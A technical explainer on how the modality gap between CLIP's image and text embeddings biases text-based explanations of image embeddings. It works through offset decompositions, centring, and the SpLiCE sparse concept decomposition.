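# How the modality gap affects text-based explanations of CLIP image embeddings

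## Image and text embeddings in CLIP, and the gap between them

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. A photograph and a sentence describing it receive embeddings that point in similar directions, so a program can compare pictures with words using simple arithmetic. Researchers also use this arithmetic to explain what the networks compute, by comparing an image embedding with the embeddings of words to identify what it contains. However, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. This separation, called the modality gap, can bias the comparisons on which such explanations rest.

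### Training and zero-shot classification

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which share no weights. Both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions (512 in the smaller versions) and rescale them to length one. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors, *x* and *y*, equals their dot product, *x · y*. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

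The training set held 400 million image–caption pairs from the web, according to *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed CLIP as a tool for grading captions. Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs. Within a batch there are *N* matched combinations of image and caption and *N*² − *N* mismatched ones. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, contains this term for image *i*:

−log [ exp(*xᵢ · yᵢ* / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*xᵢ · yⱼ* / τ) ]

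Here *xᵢ* is the image's embedding, *yᵢ* is the embedding of its own caption, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for the image. A second term uses the probability of picking the right image for each caption, and the loss averages the two terms. The temperature τ is a learned number that ended at 1/100 in CLIP, so each cosine is multiplied by 100. If the right caption's cosine is 0.05 higher than another caption's, the right caption is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. The right caption therefore needs only a small lead over the others, and its cosine doesn't have to be close to 1. Every cosine in the formula compares an image with a text. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) points out that no term pushes images away from other images or captions away from other captions.

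The trained encoders can sort images into classes without any labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot classification. For example, to classify a photograph as a dog, wolf or car, the user embeds the phrases "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a wolf" and "a photo of a car", then computes the cosine between each phrase's embedding and the photograph's. With invented but realistic cosines of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18, the formula above gives probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.01%, so the prediction is "dog".

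For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual method averages the embeddings of about 80 descriptions per class into one text vector. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured 60% accuracy this way for a small CLIP model, against 75% for a linear classifier they trained directly on the image embeddings. Some of that difference comes from the labelled examples used in training, but the image embeddings also hold class information that the text vectors do not pick out.

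### Reading image embeddings with words

The phrases don't have to be class names. A user can also embed "striped" or "taken at night", treat the result as an axis (a text direction), and measure any image embedding along it. This method is appealing largely because it requires no annotation and works with any vocabulary.

Three kinds of tool build on CLIP's shared embedding space for images and text. A sparse decomposition approximates an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text directions from a fixed list, called the concept dictionary. For example, a photograph might be represented by weights on "dog", "grass" and "leash". Component labelling attaches phrases to parts of the image encoder, such as its attention heads, which pass information between patches of the image. It does this by finding the text directions that best match what each part contributes to the embedding. A concept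 bottleneck model is a classifier that scores named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone.

An explanation from any of these tools is faithful if the concepts it names match what the representation encodes. A classifier can be accurate even if its explanations are unfaithful. For example, a bottleneck classifier might reliably recognise gulls partly from a score labelled "webbed feet" that actually rises with the amount of open water in the picture.

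### The size of the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* and measured it on 5,000 image–caption pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They subtracted the mean text embedding from the mean image embedding. In CLIP, the resulting vector, called the offset, had a length of 0.82, out of a maximum of 2 for embeddings of length one.

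They also compared embeddings within each modality. Random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with cosines rarely more than 0.1 from zero. The average cosine between CLIP embeddings was 0.47 for pairs of images and 0.51 for pairs of texts, and all of the about 25 million cosines in each modality were positive. Each modality thus fills only a narrow cone, and the two cones point in different directions. They found the same separation in models that pair text with video or medical images, and in one for amino-acid sequences.

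The gap appears across a range of embedding sizes. When Liang and colleagues trained four models from scratch with 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, the distance between the mean image and text embeddings stayed between 0.34 and 0.35. In a very small space, however, the two groups can merge, as they did when Fahim and colleagues trained a three-dimensional CLIP on 1,000 COCO pairs.

In CLIP, two unrelated photographs are on average closer together than a photograph and its own caption. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average similarity of 30.48 for COCO pairs after division by the temperature, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30. Liang and colleagues' figures give an average cosine of 0.47 among images and 0.51 among texts, and a distance of 0.82 between the image and text means. The square of that distance is very nearly the average cosine among images, plus the average among texts,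 minus twice the average between images and texts. The average cosine between a photograph and somebody else's caption is therefore about 0.15.

Reported similarity levels vary. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives averages of about 0.3 within a modality and about 0 across modalities, also on COCO. In both sets of figures, similarity is much higher within a modality than across modalities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, describe a search engine that ignores this difference and, for the text query "Mountain Fuji", ranks a picture of the mountain below the unrelated sentence "this is a great paper".

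### The gap in later encoders

Newer models also have the gap. Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 use a different loss, which classifies each image–text pair separately as matching or not, instead of comparing the captions in a batch against each other. SigLIP 2, from 2025, adds further training objectives. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the distance between the means in SigLIP, SigLIP 2, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, using COCO, ImageNet and a sample of LAION, a large collection of captioned web images.

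| Encoder | LAION | COCO | ImageNet | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 60% |
| CLIP, large | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 73% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 63% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 72% |
| SigLIP | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 73% |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 75% |

The most accurate model in the table has one of the widest gaps, so good zero-shot accuracy does not indicate a small gap. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) compared 98 models and found either no correlation or a weakly positive one between gap size and performance. They attribute the positive correlation to factors that affect both, such as model size, and found signs of a negative correlation after controlling for these factors.

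*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) includes a theorem that suggests why SigLIP models have a gap. If training ends with a positive cosine for every matched pair and a negative one for every mismatched pair, and there are at least two more pairs than dimensions, then a flat boundary through the origin separates all the images from nearly all the texts. At the scale of SigLIP 2, with about ten billion pairs and a thousand dimensions, at most about a thousand texts are exceptions. CLIP also has a gap, although it does not reach the ideal end state that the theorem describes, since its mismatched pairs have an average cosine of 0.15.

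Results from 2026 are more varied. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained CLIP further on COCO with its ordinary loss and measured a distance of 0.88. A linear classifier could tell images from texts 99.98% of the time. When they changed the loss to also compare images with images and texts with texts, the distance fell to between 0.05 and 0.12. In *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which covers models for Vietnamese captions, training with SigLIP's loss produced two distinct clusters. Training with CLIP's loss produced no visible gap in a two-dimensional plot, though such a plot can hide a separation that exists in the full space.

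Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues argue that the embeddings of two randomly initialised encoders start out in different cones and that the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. Fahim and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss itself, because a gap appeared even when they trained two image encoders on identical images and the embeddings initially overlapped. Mager and colleagues also attribute it to the loss, but only at low temperatures. Schrodi and colleagues argue that the main factor is that captions contain much less information than images.

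### Three descriptions of the separation

The simplest model of the gap is a constant offset, in which every text embedding equals the embedding of its image plus one fixed vector. Li and colleagues use this model as an approximation. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) offers some support for it. The study pooled image and text embeddings and found the single direction along which the pool varies most. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the two means lay along that direction. This result doesn't show whether individual pairs differ by the same vector, and the COCO figures above indicate that they do so only in part. A cosine of 0.30 between a photograph and its caption corresponds to a squared distance of 1.4. The offset contributes 0.82², or 0.67, so roughly half of the squared distance varies from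 pair to pair. *CLIPPO* (2022), which studies models that process images and text with a single network, similarly reports that matched pairs stayed more than 0.5 apart on average even where the means were within 0.1 of each other.

The distributions of image and text embeddings may also differ in shape. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) examined CLIP's embeddings before they are rescaled to length one. Images and texts each lay on a thin, tilted ellipsoidal shell away from the origin, and two of the 512 coordinates were enough to distinguish COCO images from captions without error. Schrodi and colleagues found that such coordinates vary widely in one modality and hardly at all in the other. Shifting one distribution onto the other would align their centres but not their spreads.

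The groups also differ in their internal arrangement. For several sets of image classes, Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's nearest neighbours twice, once by image embeddings and once by text embeddings. They scored the disagreement from 0 (the same order) to 1 (the reverse order), with unrelated orders scoring about 0.5. CLIP scored 0.34 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and about 0.5 on sets of 100 classes. The experiment by Fahim and colleagues with identical images shows that the groups can differ in shape even when the offset between them is small. The distance between the means ended at only 0.06 on their measure, yet a linear classifier still separated the outputs of the two encoders perfectly.

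Finally, some information is present in only one modality. A caption usually names the most prominent objects, while the photograph also records the lighting, background and framing. Text also has features, such as wording, that correspond to nothing visible. Dhimoïla and colleagues looked for such content with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites embeddings as sums of a few learned vectors. Some vectors responded only to images, for example to poor cropping, and others only to texts, for example to patterns in names. A concept dictionary may have no suitable entry for such content, even if the image and text embeddings have the same mean.

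## Which comparisons a constant offset changes

The two modality means contribute to every cosine between an image and a text. This contribution cancels in only some comparisons, so the same embeddings can rank photographs correctly for a given word but rank words incorrectly for a given photograph. Expanding the inner product shows where the errors arise and which mean to subtract.

### Four terms in one cosine

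Take a large sample of images and a large sample of texts, called the reference sets. Let *x̄* be the mean embedding of the images and *ȳ* the mean embedding of the texts. An image embedding is then *x* = *x̄* + *x′*, where the remainder *x′* is whatever distinguishes this image from the average one. A text embedding is likewise *y* = *ȳ* + *y′*. Their inner product has four terms:

*x · y* = *x̄ · ȳ* + *x̄ · y′* + *x′ · ȳ* + *x′ · y′*

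- The constant, *x̄ · ȳ*, is the same for every image and every text.
- The concept term, *x̄ · y′*, depends only on the text. It is positive for a text that lies closer to the average image than texts usually do.
- The image term, *x′ · ȳ*, depends only on the image. It is positive for an image that lies closer to the average text than images usually do.
- The signal, *x′ · y′*, depends on both, and is the only term that can register a match between this image and this text.

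*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining vision models by masking concepts in their input images, gives the same expansion. It labels the signal "what we want" and the other three terms "contamination".

In CLIP embeddings of COCO, the average cosine between a photograph and another photograph's caption is about 0.15. This estimates the constant, because remainders average to zero by construction, so the concept and image terms do too. Matched pairs average about 0.30, so the signal for a photograph and its own caption averages about 0.15. The average cosine between two photographs, 0.47, is also the squared length of *x̄*, so nearly half of the squared length of a typical image embedding comes from a vector that all photographs share.

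### Ranking words and ranking photographs

Suppose a user wants to know which of two words better describes a photograph. The constant and the image term are the same for both words, so the difference between the two scores is

*x · y₁* − *x · y₂* = *x̄ ·* (*y′₁* − *y′₂*) + *x′ ·* (*y′₁* − *y′₂*)

When a user ranks words for one photograph, the concept terms still affect the order. A word with a high concept term has the same advantage over other words in every photograph. When the user ranks photographs for one word, the constant and the concept term are the same for every photograph, so only the image terms still shift the ranking. A photograph whose embedding lies close to the average text embedding then ranks higher for every query.

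In the following invented example, the word "snapshot" has a high concept term but no signal in either photograph.

| Photograph | Text | Constant | Concept term | Image term | Signal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | "snapshot" | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Dog | "dog" | 0.15 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Street sign | "snapshot" | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Street sign | "dog" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.19 |

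For the photograph of the dog, "snapshot" scores 0.01 higher than "dog", which at CLIP's temperature makes "snapshot" about 2.7 times as probable. For the word "dog", the photograph of the street sign scores higher than the photograph of the dog. Centering subtracts the mean of each modality from the embeddings in that modality, which leaves only the signal. After centering, "dog" scores 0.05 higher than "snapshot" for the photograph of the dog, and the photograph of the dog scores 0.05 higher than the photograph of the street sign for the word "dog".

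For a ranking, subtracting one mean is enough, and it has to be the mean of the item that stays fixed. To rank words for one photograph, the user subtracts the image mean:

(*x* − *x̄*) *· y* = *x′ · ȳ* + *x′ · y′*

Subtracting the image mean is enough to rank words for one photograph, because the leftover image term is the same for every word. To rank photographs for one word, the user subtracts the text mean instead, which leaves the signal and a concept term that is the same for every photograph. Tokas and colleagues do this when they search a database for images of a concept, although in their tests the correction helped with only some encoders and datasets. A comparison in which both the word and the photograph change, such as applying one threshold to all scores, requires subtracting both means.

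These results hold for inner products. Rescaling the fixed item to length one afterwards multiplies all its scores by the same number, so their order doesn't change. Rescaling the candidates divides each score by a different length, which can change the order. Sharma and Saxena measured how much such lengths matter when retrieving captions for images and images for captions. When they removed the direction separating the two means from every embedding and rescaled the results, the average share of correct items found fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Correcting for the candidates' lengths raised it back to 0.84.

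Even the constant offset affects the ranking when images and texts appear in one list, as in the search for "Mountain Fuji", because the offset between two texts, *ȳ · ȳ*, is much larger than the offset between an image and a text.

The concept term for "snapshot" can be called a bias even though the word is true of the photograph, because the term has the same value for every photograph and so is no reason to choose that word for this one. Centred scores are narrower than raw scores, since they measure only what distinguishes an image from the reference set. If the reference set contained only dogs, much of what the word "dog" matches would be in *x̄*, and centring would remove it.

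### Closing the gap without removing the bias

The expansion shows that the errors can remain even when the two means coincide. The offset between the means is *g* = *x̄* − *ȳ*. Adding *g* to every text embedding moves the text mean exactly onto the image mean and changes the score to *x · y* + *x · g*. For a given photograph, the added term is the same for every word, so the ranking of words does not change before any rescaling. Subtracting *g* from every image embedding also closes the gap, but it does change the ranking, because the concept term becomes *ȳ · y′* instead of *x̄ · y′*. The bias depends on where the means lie relative to the origin, so moving both to the same point away from the origin still leaves a bias.

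Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied an intermediate case. They moved images and texts towards each other by half the offset each, so that their means coincided, and tested zero-shot classification on ten datasets. Accuracy fell as predictions became concentrated on a few classes. Algebraically, the shift adds −½ *g · y* to the score of the class with text embedding *y*. This term predicted the favoured classes well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images assigned to a class and 0.80 with the increase in that number (1 would mean identical rankings). When they subtracted the predicted bias from the scores, predictions became less concentrated on all ten datasets, and in most cases accuracy partly recovered.

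### When both bias terms vanish

Both terms are zero for every image and text if *x̄* is perpendicular to all text remainders and *ȳ* to all image remainders. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, state assumptions that guarantee this. They wanted to test image classifiers with sentences, which works only if a classifier trained on image embeddings treats a caption the way it treats the picture. They assume that:

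- every image embedding equals its caption's embedding plus the same vector *g*;
- *g* has the same inner product with every image embedding, so it is perpendicular to all differences between images;
- the image embeddings average to zero once their components along *g* are removed.

Both means then lie along *g*, while all remainders are perpendicular to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on such images gives a picture and its caption identical scores. Their proof covers a classifier that multiplies the embedding by a matrix *W* and is trained to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The component along *g* is the same in every image, so any weight on it adds the same amount to every image's scores. Because the targets average to zero over the training images, this can only increase the error, and it also increases the penalty. Training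 therefore ends with *Wg* = 0. Since a picture and its caption differ only by *g*, their scores are the same.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how closely real embeddings meet these assumptions. For CLIP on COCO, the difference between a photograph's embedding and its caption's had an average length of 1.18, with a standard deviation of 0.03. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also finds nearly equal distances between matched pairs and treats the gap as constant on that basis, but vectors of equal length can point in different directions. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the cosine between one pair's difference and the average difference was 0.70, whereas a constant vector would give 1. The constant model fits better after averaging over all the images and captions of a class, with cosines of 0.94 on COCO and 0.83 on ImageNet.

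If the offset is perpendicular to image content, its cosine with each image remainder should be near zero. The measured cosines were 0.00 ± 0.06. The average is weak evidence because the remainders sum to zero, and so do their inner products with any fixed vector. The spread is more informative. A random direction in 512 dimensions would give a spread of about 0.04, so the offset is almost as unrelated to an image's content as a random direction. Multiplied by the typical lengths of a remainder (0.73) and of the offset (0.82), a spread of 0.06 in the cosine becomes about 0.036 in the inner product, roughly a quarter of the average signal for a matched pair. The spread was larger in a model for medical images (0.10) and in one for amino-acid sequences (0.13).

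This measurement covers images, but the concept term depends on the remainders of texts. Sato and colleagues provide some evidence about texts, because they found that *g · y* predicts which classes are assigned too many images. If the offset were perpendicular to all text content, *g · y* would be the same for every class and could not predict this.

The third assumption, that the mean image and text embeddings both lie along *g*, is the least accurate. Zhang and colleagues removed the component along *g* from the image embeddings, averaged each of the 512 coordinates, and reported values of 0.00 ± 0.02. These values are individually small, but 512 of them with a spread of 0.02 form a vector of length 0.02 × √512, or about 0.45, which is more than half the length of the offset. Liang and colleagues' figures for COCO also contradict the assumption. They imply a cosine of about 0.3 between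 the two means, whereas it would be 1 or −1 if both lay along *g*.

This shared part of the means produces a bias even if the offset is exactly perpendicular to all content. In that case *g · y′* = 0, so *x̄ · y′* equals *ȳ · y′*, and the concept term measures how close a text lies to the average text. Levi and Gilboa call this closeness conformity and define it as an item's average cosine with the other items in its modality. For embeddings of length one, conformity is the inner product with the modality's mean. They found that it was high for common scenes and lower for unusual captions. The concept term would therefore favor common phrases over rare ones for every photograph.

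Zhang and colleagues also tested their prediction about classifiers by training a linear classifier on COCO image embeddings to detect 80 kinds of object, then giving it caption embeddings. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found, averaged over the 80 kinds. The classifier scored 68% on images and 54% on captions. When they centred each modality before training and testing, the score on captions rose to 62% and the score on images stayed at 68%. Under their assumptions, the two scores would have matched even without centring. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from captions that leave out objects in the picture.

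Text descriptions can still expose a classifier's large errors. Zhang and colleagues trained a bird classifier on photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. From text descriptions of waterbirds on land, they predicted 33% accuracy, and the accuracy on real photographs was 32%. The estimates were much less reliable in a test with synthetic shapes. The accuracy estimated from text for red triangles was 57%, but the accuracy on images was over 99%.

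### Accurate classification with biased readings

Zero-shot accuracy is a poor check on these biases. Classification compares several texts for one image, and the image term is the same for each text, so it has no effect on the predicted class or on accuracy. The image term could still be large enough to ruin a ranking of photographs by "striped". It also matters when a classifier takes concept scores from many images as its inputs.

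The concept term affects classification, but often too weakly to change the predicted class. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove that removing a bias reverses the order of two candidates exactly when the bias favours the one with the weaker signal by more than the difference in signal. Class descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf" share most of their wording, so their concept terms are probably similar, and a class with a clearly stronger signal still ranks first. A concept dictionary mixes nouns, adjectives and phrases about style or lighting, so its entries have less in common. A list of thousands also contains many near-ties that a small bias can reorder.

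Even when the texts being compared are all class names, a constant offset can change many predictions with little effect on average accuracy. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the same vector from every image embedding and left the class text embeddings unchanged. This vector was the component of the mean image embedding along the direction separating the modalities. Across 15 combinations of encoder and dataset, 27% of predictions changed, while average accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%. About 7.8% of images went from a right answer to a wrong one, about 5.8% went from wrong to right, and about 13.5% went from one wrong class to another. An explanation that listed the predicted concepts would have changed for more than a quarter of the images.

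The drop in accuracy also shows that the bias does not simply harm classification. CLIP's training adjusted the encoders so that raw cosines, with all four terms included, would pick out the right partner. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, asked what score this training implies. In the loss, they replaced all the mismatched texts with the mean text and all the mismatched images with the mean image, and arrived at

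(*x* − ½*x̄*) *·* (*y* − ½*ȳ*)

When multiplied out, this score keeps the whole signal and half of both the concept term and the image term. It improved retrieval of the top result by about one percentage point on average. By this argument, the raw cosine gives the bias terms too much weight, but the training objective does not require removing them entirely. The case for removing them entirely from an explanation depends on what the reader wants to know about a particular image, and the most predictive score may not give the best description of that image.

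### Points and displacements

All of this applies to embeddings of whole images and whole texts. These are points: each lies in the region of its modality and contains that modality's mean. The difference between two points of the same modality is a displacement, and the mean has already cancelled:

*y₁* − *y₂* = (*ȳ* + *y′₁*) − (*ȳ* + *y′₂*) = *y′₁* − *y′₂*

In the invented example, the direction from "snapshot" to "dog" scores −0.01 on the photograph of the dog and −0.06 on the street sign. The dog now ranks first, and the difference of 0.05 equals the true difference in signal. Both scores are still misleadingly negative because the image mean contributes −0.06 to each, which shifts the zero point without affecting the order. A user who wants to interpret whether a score is positive or negative also has to subtract the image mean from the photographs' embeddings.

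Subtracting one image embedding from another cancels the image mean, but the text mean still affects the result if that difference is compared with a text embedding. Tokas and colleagues make this comparison to choose the best way of hiding a concept, such as blurring a region or filling it with black. They subtract the masked image's embedding from the original's and compare the difference with the concept's text embedding. The text mean would favour whichever mask moves the image furthest from the average text, so they centre the text embedding first. When the difference between two images is compared with the difference between two words, both means cancel.

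Subtracting a mean from a displacement introduces an error. If a user subtracted the text mean from the direction between "snapshot" and "dog", the scores in the example would become −0.14 and −0.25. The difference between the two photographs' scores would grow from 0.05 to 0.11, and the extra 0.06 is the difference between their image terms.

A weighted sum of text embeddings contains the text mean *ȳ* multiplied by the sum of the weights. The average of 80 descriptions of a class has a total weight of 1, so it contains the mean once and is a point. "Dog" minus "snapshot" has a total weight of 0, so the mean cancels and the result is a displacement. "Dog" plus "grass" has a total weight of 2, so removing its mean requires subtracting *ȳ* twice. Adding a text point to an image embedding also adds the text mean, but adding a text displacement does not.

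A trained model can contain displacement vectors that nobody computed by subtraction. One example is the weight vector *w* of a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) trained on image embeddings with a squared penalty on its weights and none on its intercept. At the end of training, *w* is a weighted sum of the training embeddings whose coefficients add up to zero, so the image mean cancels. A user who treats *w* as an image and subtracts *x̄* before looking for matching words changes each word's score by −*x̄ · y*. The subtraction therefore removes a contribution from each word's concept term that is present in a photograph's score but not in *w*'s.

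## Explaining an image embedding as a sum of words

If a program ranks words for a photograph one at a time, the top of the list may contain "dog", "puppy" and "terrier" but miss the lawn the dog is lying on. A sparse decomposition instead chooses a few words together, so that their weighted sum comes close to the image embedding. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced the standard method, SpLiCE, in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. Because SpLiCE allows only positive weights, the modality gap can reorder the words or, in an extreme case, leave none at all.

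### How SpLiCE chooses words

To build a concept dictionary that would suit any photograph, Bhalla and colleagues collected the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of 400 million LAION images, excluding captions marked as unsafe. They removed near-duplicates so that no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also removed phrases whose embedding was almost the average of the embeddings of their two words. The dictionary consists of the 10,000 most common remaining words and the 5,000 most common remaining phrases, with entries such as "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party".

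Let *z* be the image embedding and let the columns of the matrix *C* be the dictionary's embeddings, all centred and rescaled to length one. The aim is to find a list of weights *w*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which *Cw* points in nearly the same direction as *z*. An exact search through 15,000 entries is impractical, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem, a non-negative version of the lasso:

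minimise ‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2λ Σⱼ *wⱼ*, with every *wⱼ* ≥ 0

The first term is the squared distance between the sum of words and the image. The second penalizes the total weight, which makes most weights exactly zero. At the solution, every word with a positive weight has an inner product of exactly λ with the residual, *z* − *Cw*, and every other word has one of at most λ. A larger λ therefore gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words, partly because an earlier user study found that people understand explanations best when they contain fewer than 32 concepts.

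A word can match the image well and still get no weight. Suppose λ is 0.2 and "dog", "puppy" and "grass" have cosines of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.25 with the image. "Dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.85 with each other, and "grass" is perpendicular to both. "Dog" then gets a weight of 0.30 and "grass" a weight of 0.05. "Puppy" gets zero because its inner product with the residual is 0.42 − 0.30 × 0.85, about 0.17, which is below λ. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing from the embedding, and a small bias can change which of two similar words appears.

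The weights are non-negative because most concepts have no opposite. A negative amount of "tiger", for example, has no clear meaning. Even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 antonym pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centering and 0.14 after. Between a word and the same word preceded by "not", it was 0.87 before centering and 0.61 after.

### Four conditions for a decomposition

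Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that together guarantee a sparse, non-negative decomposition exists. In their model, every image or text comes from a list of concept strengths, ω, and some incidental details, ε, such as lighting and camera orientation for an image or the choice between synonyms for a text.

1. Each image or text contains only a few concepts, so most entries of ω are zero.
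2. The encoders respond to ω and ignore ε.
3. The encoders are linear in ω, so the contributions of separate concepts add up.
4. The encoders are aligned, so an image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.

The proof uses the second and third conditions to write an image embedding as a sum of single-concept image embeddings, weighted by the entries of ω. It then uses the fourth condition to replace each of these embeddings with that of the matching word. The sum has few terms because of the first condition, and the weights are non-negative because concept strengths are.

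The modality gap violates the fourth condition. If that condition held, a photograph and a caption expressing the same concepts would have a cosine similarity of 1, but matched pairs on COCO average about 0.30. Strictly, a constant offset also violates the third condition, because adding several embeddings would add the offset several times. Bhalla and colleagues present the conditions as a guide to when the method is appropriate and do not claim that they hold exactly.

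One test of linearity placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the true embedding. The same test on two joined captions gave a cosine of 0.88. Part of this agreement comes from the mean that all images share. With an average cosine of 0.3 between images, a sum of two unrelated images would have a cosine of about 0.37 with a third. The measured 0.76 is well above that, so the contributions roughly add up, but the sum leaves about 40% of the squared length of the combined embedding unexplained.

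### A worked example

Consider a space with three axes: one that separates images from texts, one for dogs and one for grass. A photograph of a dog and the two words in the dictionary have these embeddings:

| | Gap | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "dog" | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "grass" | −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The photograph's inner product with "dog" is −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28, and with "grass" it is −0.64. "Dog" correctly ranks above "grass", but because both inner products are negative, any sum that gives either word a positive weight is further from the photograph than the zero vector is. SpLiCE without centering would therefore give both words a weight of zero, for any λ.

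Allowing negative weights would not help. The signed sum closest to the image embedding has a weight of 0.22 on "dog" and −0.78 on "grass". It would explain the image mostly as an absence of grass, when the negative weight actually serves to cancel the texts' negative position on the gap axis.

Suppose the mean image embedding is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) and the mean text embedding is (−0.8, 0.3, 0.3). Subtracting each mean from the embeddings of its own modality gives (0, 0.3, −0.3) for both the photograph and "dog", and (0, −0.3, 0.3) for "grass". After rescaling, the photograph has a cosine of 1 with "dog" and −1 with "grass". With λ = 0.2, the lasso gives "dog" a weight of 0.8 and "grass" a weight of zero.

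The example exaggerates the problem, because real cosines between images and texts are small but mostly positive. Uncentred words can therefore get some weight, but they cannot come close to the image. On COCO, a caption has an average cosine of 0.30 with its photograph, and two captions have an average cosine of 0.51 with each other. If *n* captions matched one photograph this well and each other no better than average, their sum would have a cosine of

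0.30 / √(0.51 + 0.49/*n*)

with the photograph. This is 0.40 for ten captions and stays below 0.42 however many there are, because each added caption contributes the text mean again.

To avoid this, SpLiCE subtracts the mean embedding of the COCO photographs from the image embedding and the mean embedding of the dictionary from each word's embedding, then rescales the results. The photographs and the dictionary differ in content as well as modality, which affects what centering removes. To reconstruct an image embedding from the weighted sum of words, SpLiCE rescales the sum to length one, adds the image mean back and rescales again. The result lies among the image embeddings, so a classifier can use it in place of the original.

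This return is slightly inexact even when the words are perfect, because the first rescaling discards the length of the image's remainder. In the example, the restored vector has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the photograph's original embedding. With lengths typical of CLIP embeddings on COCO, it would be about 0.99, so the effect on real images is small.

Centering could also remove content that matters. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by decomposing the image mean into words. Uncentered word embeddings gave "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", and centered ones gave a similar list, including "pics" and "angle view". They concluded that the mean encodes that the input is a photograph and little about what it shows. This suggests that centering removes little of an image's dominant content, but a list of three to five words could not reveal small contributions from many common objects.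 Later work, including *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), has adopted the centering step.

### Accuracy and reconstruction

Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt image embeddings from 20 to 35 words each and used them for zero-shot classification. Accuracy fell little on most datasets:

| Dataset | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
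| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

ImageNet was harder because many of its classes are animal breeds, such as "Boston bull", that a few common words cannot describe. Accuracy rose substantially when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary, but the dictionary then contained the answers. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) retested SpLiCE with a small CLIP model and measured 42.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.9% for the original embeddings. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, SpLiCE matched the accuracy of the original embeddings on ImageNet when it used 512 words per image, but a list that long is no longer a readable explanation.

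The rebuilt embeddings could give good zero-shot accuracy without being very similar to the originals. Bhalla and colleagues compared the word dictionary with one made of random vectors and with dictionaries learned from COCO images or captions. For short lists, the word dictionary gave by far the best zero-shot accuracy. But the cosine similarity between its rebuilt embeddings and the originals was lower than for the learned dictionaries, and often no better than for the random one.

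A sum of random vectors can score higher than a correct description. Among 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the 30 closest to a given vector have an average cosine of about 0.13 with it, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.6. For CLIP on COCO, the signal between a photograph and its own caption averages 0.15, and their remainders after centring have typical lengths of 0.73 and 0.70. The cosine between the centred photograph and the centred caption is therefore about 0.29, so a list of words that reproduced the caption's embedding perfectly would score about half as much as the sum of the 30 closest random vectors.

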